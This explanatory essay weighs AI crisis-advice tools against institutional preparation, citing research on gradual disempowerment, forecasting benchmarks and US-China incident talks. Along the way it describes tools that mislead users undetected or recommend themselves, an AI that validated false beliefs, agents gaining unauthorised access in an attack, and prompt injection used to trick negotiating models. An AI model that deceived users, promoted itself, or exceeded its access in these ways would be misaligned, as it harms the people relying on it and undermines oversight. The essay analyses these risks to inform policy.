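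Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because none of them can run without human work. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably content. If AI systems do the work, that pressure disappears, and deliberate steering becomes weaker too. No AI system has to scheme for this to happen, because firms and states that insist on human control may lose to competitors that don't. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to keep it in the others, since companies that profit from automation, for instance, can spend the money on influencing the law. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could end up permanently unable to influence their own future, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

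Kulveit and colleagues argue that once firms and workers expect AI to take over a skill, they have less reason to invest in it, even before AI can do the job. A ministry might stop hiring crisis analysts because it expects a good tool in two years. Kulveit and colleagues also foresee politicians who keep the formal power to decide but ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. Anyone who wants to review the AI systems' reasoning may need more AI to do it.

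They also warn that using one part of society to correct another can move the problem instead of solving it. If the state supports people who have lost their work to AI, those people become more dependent on the state's goodwill. By analogy, a ministry that uses an AI adviser to oversee AI agents has less need to understand the agents itself, but now has to trust the adviser.

That analogy goes beyond the paper, which describes a slow drift that does not require an emergency. The idea of a sudden crisis comes from other accounts, such as Christiano's scenario of correlated failure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) connects the two by describing gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

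Kulveit and colleagues support their argument with historical parallels, such as oil-rich states that can ignore their citizens because they need little tax from them. They do not measure how far any government has moved in this direction. They also list, as an open research question, how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. A ministry would need an answer to know which kind of tool it had bought.

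People might also resist becoming dependent on AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He borrows a historian's comparison of technology to an open door, which people can decide not to walk through. Bainbridge's paper gives a small example, an automated plant she knew of where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

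Jedlička's criticism is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that pressure in one area weakens resistance in the others. But he is right that the chain is not inevitable. Resistance seems most likely where people can see what they are losing, as the plant's operators could, whereas a ministry that leaves two posts unfilled gives people little to protest about.

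### How a tool can mislead without anyone noticing

The tool described so far earned people's trust by being good, but advocates themselves describe how a tool might win that trust without deserving it. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026) considers what will happen when AI systems do much of the research needed to build such tools. Anyone willing to spend enough computing power could then build a strong one quickly. The hard part would be making sure that people trust the right tools, and that those tools lead them towards the truth even where it is difficult to check.

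Forethought considers epistemic misalignment and trust lock-in the most serious dangers. In epistemic misalignment, a tool steers its users' beliefs away from the truth without their noticing. In trust lock-in, undeserved trust in an early tool persists because the tool is already widely used. Forethought is also somewhat worried that people who rely on AI tools will gradually lose the ability to reason critically, which would make the other dangers worse.

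Epistemic misalignment arises when ground truth is weak, meaning that developers have little independent evidence of the right answer to score a system against. They can test code by running it, and they can check forecasts once the events have happened. When nobody can tell whether an explanation is correct, developers may have to reward explanations that people find convincing, and training then makes the system more convincing. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it.

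Suppose developers ask officials to rate an adviser's explanations of past crises, and use the ratings to choose between two versions of the adviser. The cautious version is right 80 per cent of the time. The confident version is right only 60 per cent of the time, but its explanations are tidier. When officials notice no mistake, they give the cautious version's explanations 7 out of 10 and the confident version's 8. They give zero to any explanation they recognise as wrong.

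If officials recognise every mistake, the cautious version gets an average rating of 5.6 and the confident one 4.8, so the developers choose the cautious version, which is more accurate. If officials recognise only one mistake in five, the averages are about 6.7 and 7.4, so the developers choose the confident version, which is less accurate. The choice switches when officials recognise about 56 per cent of mistakes, and below that level the developers would see ratings rise even though accuracy had fallen.

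A crisis adviser answers some questions whose answers can be checked later and some whose answers can't. During a blackout, anyone can check on day five a forecast of how many households would lack power on day four, and an inquiry may eventually establish what caused the blackout. But nobody will learn what would have happened if the minister had waited another day, which the adviser's recommendation depended on. For this reason, Forethought worries less about forecasting than about conceptual research, where it is hard to tell whether an idea clarifies a problem or only feels satisfying.

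Developers could rely on careful human judges, whose relative cost rises as AI does more of the other work. AI judges are cheaper, but developers then need a way to keep the first judge's small errors from growing as later systems learn from it.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with an AI system, gives some evidence that people can miss this kind of error. Some users adopted false beliefs that the AI had validated, then acted on them by filing documents, ending relationships or moving away. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. However, these users were making private decisions, whereas a minister has colleagues who can object.

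Commercial incentives could also make a tool less truthful. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI developers will be tempted to train away any concerns their models have about AI development. The warning is about advice on how fast to develop AI, but a company that built both the ministry's adviser and the agents would face a similar temptation.

### When early trust lasts

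A misleading tool would do more damage if institutions were slow to replace it, and Forethought describes how that could happen. Someone with an agenda could build a tool that appears neutral. More probably, a mediocre tool could win people's trust before better ones exist, and its maker's commercial interests could lead it to recommend itself over its rivals.

Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* adds that the effect can compound, because what AI systems write today becomes training data for later models. Some forces work against this, since distortion provokes opposition, people find new ways to judge what is true, and information from other countries limits how far beliefs can drift. But Forethought worries that AI changes much faster than people adapt.

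The danger is smaller when users can check an answer for themselves. A reader commenting below that essay argues that AI will help more by doing the clerical work of checking and tracing claims than by having insights. A tool that traces the substation video can supply the original, so an official can check the date and learn something about the evidence as well as getting an answer. An 80 per cent estimate of what caused the blackout is harder to check.

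### How often a tool can mislead and still help

Some invented numbers show how much reliability the ministry needs. Keep the earlier figures of a 30 per cent chance of disaster without a tool and 20 per cent with a sound one. With a tool that misleads, suppose the chance is 60 per cent, because officials act confidently on a false account and stop looking for the true one. If the tool misleads in a share *p* of crises, the overall chance of disaster with it is:

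20% × (1 − *p*) + 60% × *p* = 20% + 40% × *p*

This equals 30 per cent when *p* is 25 per cent, so the tool helps on balance only if it misleads in fewer than 25 per cent of crises. The threshold is that low because a misleading tool worsens the result by 30 percentage points, while a sound one improves it by only 10.

The break-even point depends heavily on how much harm misleading advice does. If such advice raised the chance of disaster to only 40 per cent, the tool could mislead in up to half of all crises before the ministry would be better off without it. Checking the advice also raises the break-even point, because it reduces the harm. If officials recognise misleading advice half the time and go back to working without the tool, the chance of disaster when the tool misleads falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and the break-even point rises from 25 to 40 per cent.

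Suppose the ministry's own skills have decayed, so that working without the tool leads to disaster 40 per cent of the time instead of 30. With the original figure of 60 per cent for a misleading tool, the break-even point rises to 50 per cent, even though the tool has not improved, because working without it has become riskier. A tool that misleads in 40 per cent of crises produces a 36 per cent chance of disaster, which is worse than the 30 per cent the ministry started with but better than the 40 per cent it would now face alone. Officials comparing today's options would be right to keep it, so dependence can persist even when nobody overestimates the tool.

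An average can also hide the cases that matter most. If the tool is reliable in storms and cable faults but misleading when AI systems are involved, the ministry could record a rate well below 25 per cent and still do worse in the crises that advocates have in mind.

### If the tools will arrive anyway

The expectation that companies would build these tools anyway, which Forethought partly shares, is a reason not to fund them. Advocates can also use it in their defence, by arguing that early builders are responsible only for the difference they make. In the earlier example, the special effort mattered only if the crisis fell in the four months it gained, a chance of 4 in 24. If the tool misleads in 40 per cent of crises, it raises the chance of disaster in a crisis by six percentage points. On this view, the early builders are responsible for only one percentage point overall, which is six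 times 4/24.

The same reasoning also reduces the early builders' credit. If the tool misleads in 10 per cent of crises, it lowers the chance of disaster by six points, of which they can again claim one. Advocates who consider four months long enough to be worth funding must also accept that someone can be blamed for the results. The reply reduces the stakes but does not settle whether the tool is above or below the 25 per cent threshold.

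An early tool does more good when it takes the place of a worse one. Suppose a careless company would have sold the ministry a tool that misleads in 40 per cent of crises, but a careful builder first supplies one that misleads in 20 per cent. The chance of disaster is then 28 per cent instead of 36, though it would be 30 with no tool at all. If the ministry sticks with its first choice, trust lock-in is an advantage. Forethought similarly argues that some tool will get the first-mover advantage in any case, and that it might be bad if the people most worried about lock-in left that position to others.

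This is a good answer for a ministry that would have bought a tool anyway, provided the careful builder really is more careful than other vendors, which is hard to establish where there is little reliable ground truth. But if the ministry would otherwise have kept its duty officers for several more years, the tool makes it dependent on AI sooner.

### Whether people depend on AI already

Advocates can also point out that people already consult general chatbots, and probably do so in emergencies, so an institution without a purpose-built tool is not free of AI. The chatbot Grok spent hours producing grotesque messages in which it called itself "MechaHitler", and then briefly went offline. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* says that after Grok returned, millions of people went on treating it as an oracle for factual questions. That estimate is imprecise, and the example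 doesn't involve an emergency. It also partly supports critics, because it suggests that people may keep relying on a system even after a spectacular public failure.

Refusing to build crisis tools would not keep AI out of crisis rooms, because staff could still turn to general chatbots. A duty officer who does so may get an answer from a system that nobody has tested for the purpose, and the ministry may have no record of the exchange. A purpose-built tool could be better tested and keep better records. But a ministry is unlikely to abolish the officer's job because staff use a chatbot unofficially. It is much more likely to do so after approving a system that does the officer's work, so the official tool can still cause a loss of skill that the chatbot would not.

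### Whether people need tools to notice the problem

Forethought argues that gradual disempowerment is very difficult to notice and stop without better awareness, which its tools are meant to provide. Kulveit and colleagues largely agree in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They want to measure, for example, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and they recommend investing in tools for forecasting, cooperation and bargaining. They would also require AI systems' outputs to be understandable enough for people to navigate law and science on their own. Critics therefore can't cite the paper as an argument against all such tools.

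But a slow loss of control leaves time to check the tool that measures it. Officials could spend months comparing its findings with staff lists, budgets and old records, do some of the counting without AI, and correct any mistakes the following year. The minister in the blackout has only until hour 72, so the reply is much stronger for a tool that tracks how many decisions the ministry has handed to AI than for one used to find the cause of the blackout. The tracking tool might also have shown the ministry, before the power failed, that it was losing the duty officers who could work without the morning briefing.

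## The case for settling authority and agreements first

Suppose the ministry had kept its duty officers, and its tool was right about the blackout. Soon after hour 20, officials would know that the logistics company's agents were interfering with two substations. Even with a better forecast, they would still have to find out whether the ministry's power to close a whole data centre also lets it order the provider to suspend one customer, who at the provider can do that at night, and which hospitals would need help if the order went wrong.

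Some researchers who study planning for AI crises regard settling authority and agreements as the main difficulty. In a fast crisis, the scarce things are a responsible body, the legal power to act, contacts who answer the phone, and agreements with the other organisations involved. Until an institution has these, better analysis changes little because nobody can act on it.

Putting authority first is a claim about priority, and Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) do not argue against AI tools. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, they even tried out language models as raters. They do not compare spending on institutions with spending on tools, so the case for putting authority first is partly an inference from what they think governments lack.

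### Rating what a government would need

Governments usually rank threats by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those near the top. Mengesha and colleagues think this approach works badly for AI, because experts disagree widely about what will happen and when. The approach has also failed for more familiar threats. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the UK did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread, and its preparations proved ineffective against Covid.

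The alternative is to ask what a government would need to be able to do in many crises, without guessing which is most likely. Mengesha and colleagues begin with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats involving AI, and cyber threats involving AI. Each class has three axes with two values each, which gives eight combinations to fill. For loss of control, the axes are whether the AI capability is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. When several scenarios fit a combination, they choose the most severe one.

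Fixing the axes beforehand keeps planners' current worries from dominating the scenario library unnoticed. US emergency planners once used a set of 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and this skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorist attacks.

The next step is to rate government capabilities against each scenario. A capability here is an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI system already in use. Raters ask whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score, from one to three, how much it would help and how much harm it would itself cause.

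Finally, a decision rule turns the ratings into priorities. Mengesha and colleagues tried five rules and, for each one, scored every capability by the share of scenarios in which it satisfied the rule.

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No-regret | is needed, helps at least partly and does no severe harm |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
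| Do-no-harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | meets the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens human existence |

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries were the two kinds of coordination that ranked highest under most of the rules. If a larger study found the same, a government could start on both before deciding how much risk it is willing to take.

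The results were different under the decisive-only rule. Mobilising institutions met it in only 4 per cent of the 28 scenarios (about one), while containing an AI system in use met it in 32 per cent (about nine), the highest share for any capability. Coordination therefore seems to help in many crises but seldom to end one by itself. In the blackout, a good contact list would save the ministry hours, but somebody would still need the authority and the technical means to cut the agents off.

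The ratings also suggest that a response can fail because of a single gap. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no realistic substitute for any of the 12. This matters for the order of work. In an example with invented numbers, each of 12 capabilities has an independent 90 per cent chance of being ready, so the chance that all of them are ready is 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent. If one of them, the legal power to cut off the agents, had only a 10 per cent chance, the overall figure would fall to about 3.1 per cent. Making the ministry's analysis certain to be ready would then raise it only to 3.5 per cent, whereas bringing the legal power up to 90 per cent would restore the full 28 per cent.

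The calculation would favour starting with analysis just as strongly if analysis were the weaker part. The right order therefore depends on the institution. A ministry that has clear powers but can't tell what is happening should start with the AI tool.

### How far to trust the ratings

The study is a pilot, and its results are much weaker than its method. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, without a panel of outside experts, and gave each at most two ratings. They call the collection "underpowered" and say they consider the ranking tentative. The worst-case results rest on only the seven scenarios that counted as existential. Because every scenario has equal weight, the choice of scenarios also affects the ranking, and another team would have chosen differently.

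The method estimates what a crisis would demand, assuming a generally competent government, and does not measure any real government's capacity. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose indicators for a country's vulnerability and its ability to cope with a shock and adapt over time. When they tried the framework on Australia with public data, they found some areas where the country could improve, but could not easily say whether it was prepared enough because they had no agreed standard for comparison.

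The claim that analysis can wait has another problem. The pilot can't show that analysis matters less than coordination, because it never varied how well the government understood the crisis. The raters judge each capability from the earliest moment when it is needed, it could reach its target, and a well-meaning government would know to act, so the ratings already assume that the government understands enough to act. If officials work out what is happening a day later, the same capability starts a day later and may do less good.

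Officials also may not know which scenario they are in. One axis for cyber threats is whether someone intended the harm, and the ministry can't tell that at hour 20. As in RAND's game, a plan that suits one cause may be wrong for another.

Agreeing on authority beforehand can still make some of the analysis unnecessary. Suspending the agents' access to outside systems for six hours is probably sensible whether someone has hijacked the agents or they have misread a customer's instructions. If they are helping to restore power, suspending their access could do harm, but much less than closing the data centres would. If the provider and the ministry had agreed on this measure in advance, they could take it while engineers were still arguing about the cause.

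### Plans that others can read in advance

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention. The policies specify which test results would make a company restrict or withhold a model, but include little about how companies, cloud providers and governments would act together if prevention failed. Mengesha attributes this gap to incentives, since everyone benefits from a well-coordinated response but only the organisations that prepare for it have to pay for standby staff or give up some freedom to decide later.

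The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of crisis scenarios chosen by an independent technical panel. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans stating what would trigger action, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside for it. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps and conflicts, and suggest changes. Drills and real incidents would then inform updates to the library.

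Before the blackout, the cloud provider might have filed a plan to suspend any agent that sends unauthorised commands to the grid and to phone the ministry within an hour. The hospitals might have filed a plan that relied on the provider keeping their scheduling software running in every emergency. The registry's staff could have compared the two, noticed that the hospitals' plan would fail if the data centres were shut down, and asked the hospitals to practise working on paper. Filing and comparing plans doesn't require AI, so even a ministry that is slow to adopt it could begin.

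Mengesha finds older arrangements encouraging. In the United States, designated agencies convene the owners and operators of each infrastructure sector. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain health events within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for describing nuclear incidents, so people don't have to debate terms during an emergency. But AI incidents are harder to classify than reactor faults, and the older systems developed over decades of experience.

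Companies could also file impressive plans that they have no means or intention of carrying out. Mengesha proposes linking good plans to benefits such as access to public computing power, and possibly requiring a bond that a company forfeits if it fails to act on its own trigger. Mengesha accepts that regulated companies might capture the process and that filed plans might create false confidence, but answers the objection that nobody could enforce the system by arguing that imperfect coordination now is better than perfect coordination later. That seems right if organisations rehearse their plans, which would expose the empty ones. Without rehearsals, the ministry could trust a filed promise as uncritically as it might trust a confident briefing from its AI tool.

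One piece of the paper's evidence partly supports the other side. In laboratory games about climate change, players had to contribute enough together to avoid a catastrophe, and cooperation collapsed when nobody knew where the danger threshold lay. Mengesha concludes that actors should reveal how they intend to respond, since uncertainty about others discourages everyone. But a tool that reduced uncertainty about the threshold might also help them cooperate. Analysis and agreement can each make the other easier, which counts against doing them in a strict order.

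Mengesha considers a global registry unrealistic while governments distrust one another, and suggests starting with single countries, small groups of allies or particular industries, using procedures that could be linked later. In the capability-planning paper, Mengesha and colleagues recommend two even easier measures: naming a lead institution for each class of crisis, and checking which working relationships with AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators already exist. They cite research by the think tank Chatham House, which found that governments built their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and Covid rather than beforehand.

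### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The most prominent recent attempt to settle something in advance is an agreement between the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents. It took a long time to reach. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the two governments first held high-level talks on AI dangers in 2023. When delegations met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to US export controls. That November the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the next US administration at first showed little interest in continuing.

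In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a separate channel for incidents. The statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. Neither statement explains how the channel would work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, noted that the White House had given no start date and that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to share.

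In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. They may have settled some of this privately.

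In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff. Triolo thought a likely trigger for notification would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country, as agents built on OpenAI models did when they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital.

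Triolo's order matters because a government can't warn another about an incident that no company has reported to it. If the blackout had spread across a border, the ministry could have called its neighbour at hour 6, but with three conflicting explanations it would have had little to pass on. Even without knowing the cause, the ministry could still have helped by making clear that it was not launching an attack.

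Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened its restrictions on AI chips. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said the next day that the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

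That promise applies to emergency delegation, but it is weak. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without defined limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A commander who approves a recommendation without time to question it is "involved" in the same way as the minister who signed the shutdown order. An agreement that specified how much time a person must have to review a decision, and what information they must see, would be harder to negotiate but much more useful.

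### Whether AI can help to produce agreement

Advocates of crisis tools reply that AI can itself help people settle who has authority and reach agreements. Forethought's facilitation and negotiation designs are meant to do this.

The history of the US–China channel gives the reply some support. In 2024 the Chinese delegation did not take the danger of runaway AI seriously, and without a shared view of the problem the talks made no progress. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a powerful model from the AI company Anthropic, prompted the new discussions in 2026. Governments may therefore need to understand a danger better before they can agree about it. But an existing dangerous capability changed people's minds, and no analysis tool was needed to persuade them.

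Experiments provide more direct evidence that AI can mediate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known ones in 2024, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. The experiments used a system called the Habermas Machine and had 5,734 participants in total. Members of small groups each wrote an opinion on a public policy question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined those predictions under a voting rule to choose one. Members then criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it.

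Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, who were other participants and not professionals, 56 per cent of the time. This is a modest advantage, since 50 per cent would mean no preference. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. On average, groups moved about eight percentage points closer to agreement. The results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members were chosen to represent the UK population. The experiments show that a machine can quickly draft an acceptable group statement, which could help when 300 people need to comment on a plan.

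In newer research, AI systems bargain on people's behalf. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun et al., 2025) describes a competition in which entrants wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with one another more than 100,000 times. Agents with a warm manner tended to do better, much as theories of human negotiation would predict. Some entrants also used prompt injection, a message that tricks the other side's model into following the sender's instructions. In a game, the tricked side loses some points, but a government whose negotiator was tricked could reveal the least it would accept.

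Bargaining between rivals in an emergency differs from both kinds of test. The Habermas Machine's participants had little reason to lie about their opinions, and agreeing to a group statement committed them to nothing. In the blackout, the logistics company may be liable for the damage, the provider wants to protect its customers' records, and a neighbouring government may be hiding how it got its information, so each would gain by not telling the mediator the whole truth. The machine also did not check facts, which are much of what people disagree about in a crisis.

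A voting rule can also select a statement that a minority dislikes. That may be acceptable in a citizens' assembly, but a state that dislikes the terms can refuse them. If both sides accept, each still needs a way to confirm that the other has kept its word. Both also have to trust the mediator from the start. Jake Sullivan, who was US national security adviser during the earlier talks, said that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. They would probably be just as suspicious of a mediator built by an American company.

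Years before the power fails, the ministry could begin using an AI facilitator to collect objections to a draft shutdown plan from the grid operator, the cloud provider and the hospitals, and to revise the draft until all of them could accept it. This is the task closest to what the experiments tested. The parties would have time to check the wording and rehearse the plan, and parliament could give the ministry any legal powers it turned out to need.

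## Whether AI tools improve judgement in a crisis

In the earlier calculations, a sound tool cut the ministry's chance of disaster from 30 to 20 per cent. Those numbers were invented, and researchers have not yet produced real ones. They have tested separate parts of the job, including detecting events, summarising reports, predicting what comes next and choosing what to do. Prediction has by far the most evidence, because anyone can score a forecast once its date has passed.

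### How forecasts are scored

A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a tool gives an 80 per cent chance that a hospital district will have power by noon on day four. Its score will be:

- (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the power is back
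- (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is not

A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Squaring the difference penalises exaggeration. If events of this kind happen 80 per cent of the time, a forecaster who says 80 per cent will have an average score of 0.16 (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64), while one who says 95 per cent to sound decisive will average about 0.18. But the gap is small, and a single bad score may just be bad luck, so it takes many questions to tell a good forecaster from an overconfident one. A ministry that has one serious blackout in ten years can't judge its tool on blackouts alone.

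### AI against expert forecasters

The usual human benchmark is the superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems on the institute's leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI. ForecastBench generates some questions from data series such as interest rates and takes others from prediction platforms, whose questions are more often about one-off events. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions, though only slightly.

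However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, criticises this comparison in *Not So Fast*. It says that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally do better by working in teams and revising often. It also objects that some of the platform questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are nothing like the ones its clients ask. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges the problem with the old baseline and has planned a new round.

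AI systems can also do well on platform questions by repeating the market price. Good Judgment points out that forecasts by one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench entrants with those prices, using results up to 11 August. Of the entrants with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none did better after a correction for the number of tests. Without a correction, five hundred tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would show about 25 entrants beating the market by chance, even if all were exactly as good as it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so the human forecasters did not beat the price either. The role of market prices in these scores matters to the ministry because there may be no price to copy at hour 6 of a blackout.

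Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, projected in February that AI systems could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Its tournaments make a fairer comparison than ForecastBench because the professionals answer the same questions as the bots in the same season, and Metaculus hides the professionals' answers from the bots. In spring 2026, ten professionals and the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, on subjects from Tesla's deliveries to nuclear risks. Metaculus combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast and compared the two. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

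| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Statistically clear win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published in December. The professionals' lead was so small that chance could easily explain it. In the individual rankings, people still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of ten, so a ministry would gain little by averaging every tool on the market.

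An AI system also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, on 5 September 2026. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars building it. However, the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions ran for at most four months. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen compares such tournaments to exhibition matches but thinks AI can no longer be dismissed.

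On ordinary questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people, and much faster. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. The minister has 72 hours, so a forecast that takes a week would arrive too late, and a faster tool only has to match the experts' accuracy to be useful to her.

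### Why a crisis without precedents is harder

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened, and adjust it for what is unusual about the case. This is hard when nobody knows which events are similar. Suppose that 10 per cent of blackouts caused by software faults last more than three days, compared with 50 per cent of those caused by attacks. If the ministry's tool puts the chance of an attack at 20 per cent, it should forecast an 18 per cent chance of a long blackout, but if it puts the chance of an attack at 80 per cent, it should forecast 42 per cent. The forecast depends on how likely an attack is, which officials are still arguing about.

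The minister's question also differs in kind from those in the tournaments. She wants to know how long the blackout will last if she closes the data centres, and how long if she doesn't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay based partly on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, calls these conditional forecasts. When the institute tested AI systems on them about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The researchers expected gradual improvement but still thought AI was behind the top superforecasters on conditional forecasts, and they were preparing a better test.

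Even an accurate conditional forecast could mislead the minister. Suppose governments have faced 20 similar blackouts, half severe and half mild, and that closing data centres shortened both kinds.

| | Average length with a shutdown | Average length without one |
|---|---|---|
| Severe blackouts | 50 hours (8 cases) | 60 hours (2 cases) |
| Mild blackouts | 15 hours (2 cases) | 20 hours (8 cases) |
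| All blackouts | 43 hours | 28 hours |

Blackouts with a shutdown lasted 15 hours longer on average because governments mostly ordered shutdowns in severe blackouts. A tool that forecast from the bottom row would correctly associate shutdowns with long blackouts, but the minister would be wrong to conclude that a shutdown would make hers longer. She needs a causal forecast, which compares cases that differ only in the decision. Astral Codex Ten describes a possible approach in which an AI system forecasts many combinations of circumstances, then compares those where everything except the decision is the same. At least one company is trying this, but no studies show how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one move and see what follows, which the ministry can't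 do with a real blackout.

The essay adds that the usual methods have a poor record of forecasting AI itself. Leading forecasters, human and AI, have repeatedly underestimated its progress. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of mathematics' famous unsolved Millennium Problems that year. These underestimates might be one large error repeated across related questions rather than a permanent weakness. But advocates of crisis tools worry most about emergencies involving new AI capabilities, so they need forecasts in the field where past experience has helped least.

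Forecasters can also go wrong by overreacting to dramatic news. Good Judgment cites the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures traders swung towards betting that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Its superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. The company argues that an AI system relying on market prices will swing when the market does. It chose an example that makes its own forecasters look good, and one bank failure can't show how AI systems behave in general. Still, the example is a reason to ask vendors how much of a tool's accuracy comes from market prices, which may be missing or distorted by panic in a crisis.

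The closest test to a real crisis is a case study of the war that began in the Middle East in February 2026. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) picked 11 turning points between 27 February and 6 March, including the first strikes, Qatar's halt to energy production and the naming of a new supreme leader in Iran. For each one, they gave leading models only the news published up to that moment and asked several questions about what might follow. Across the 11 points, 42 questions had answers that could later be checked. The models' training data ended before the war, so they could not recall how it went.

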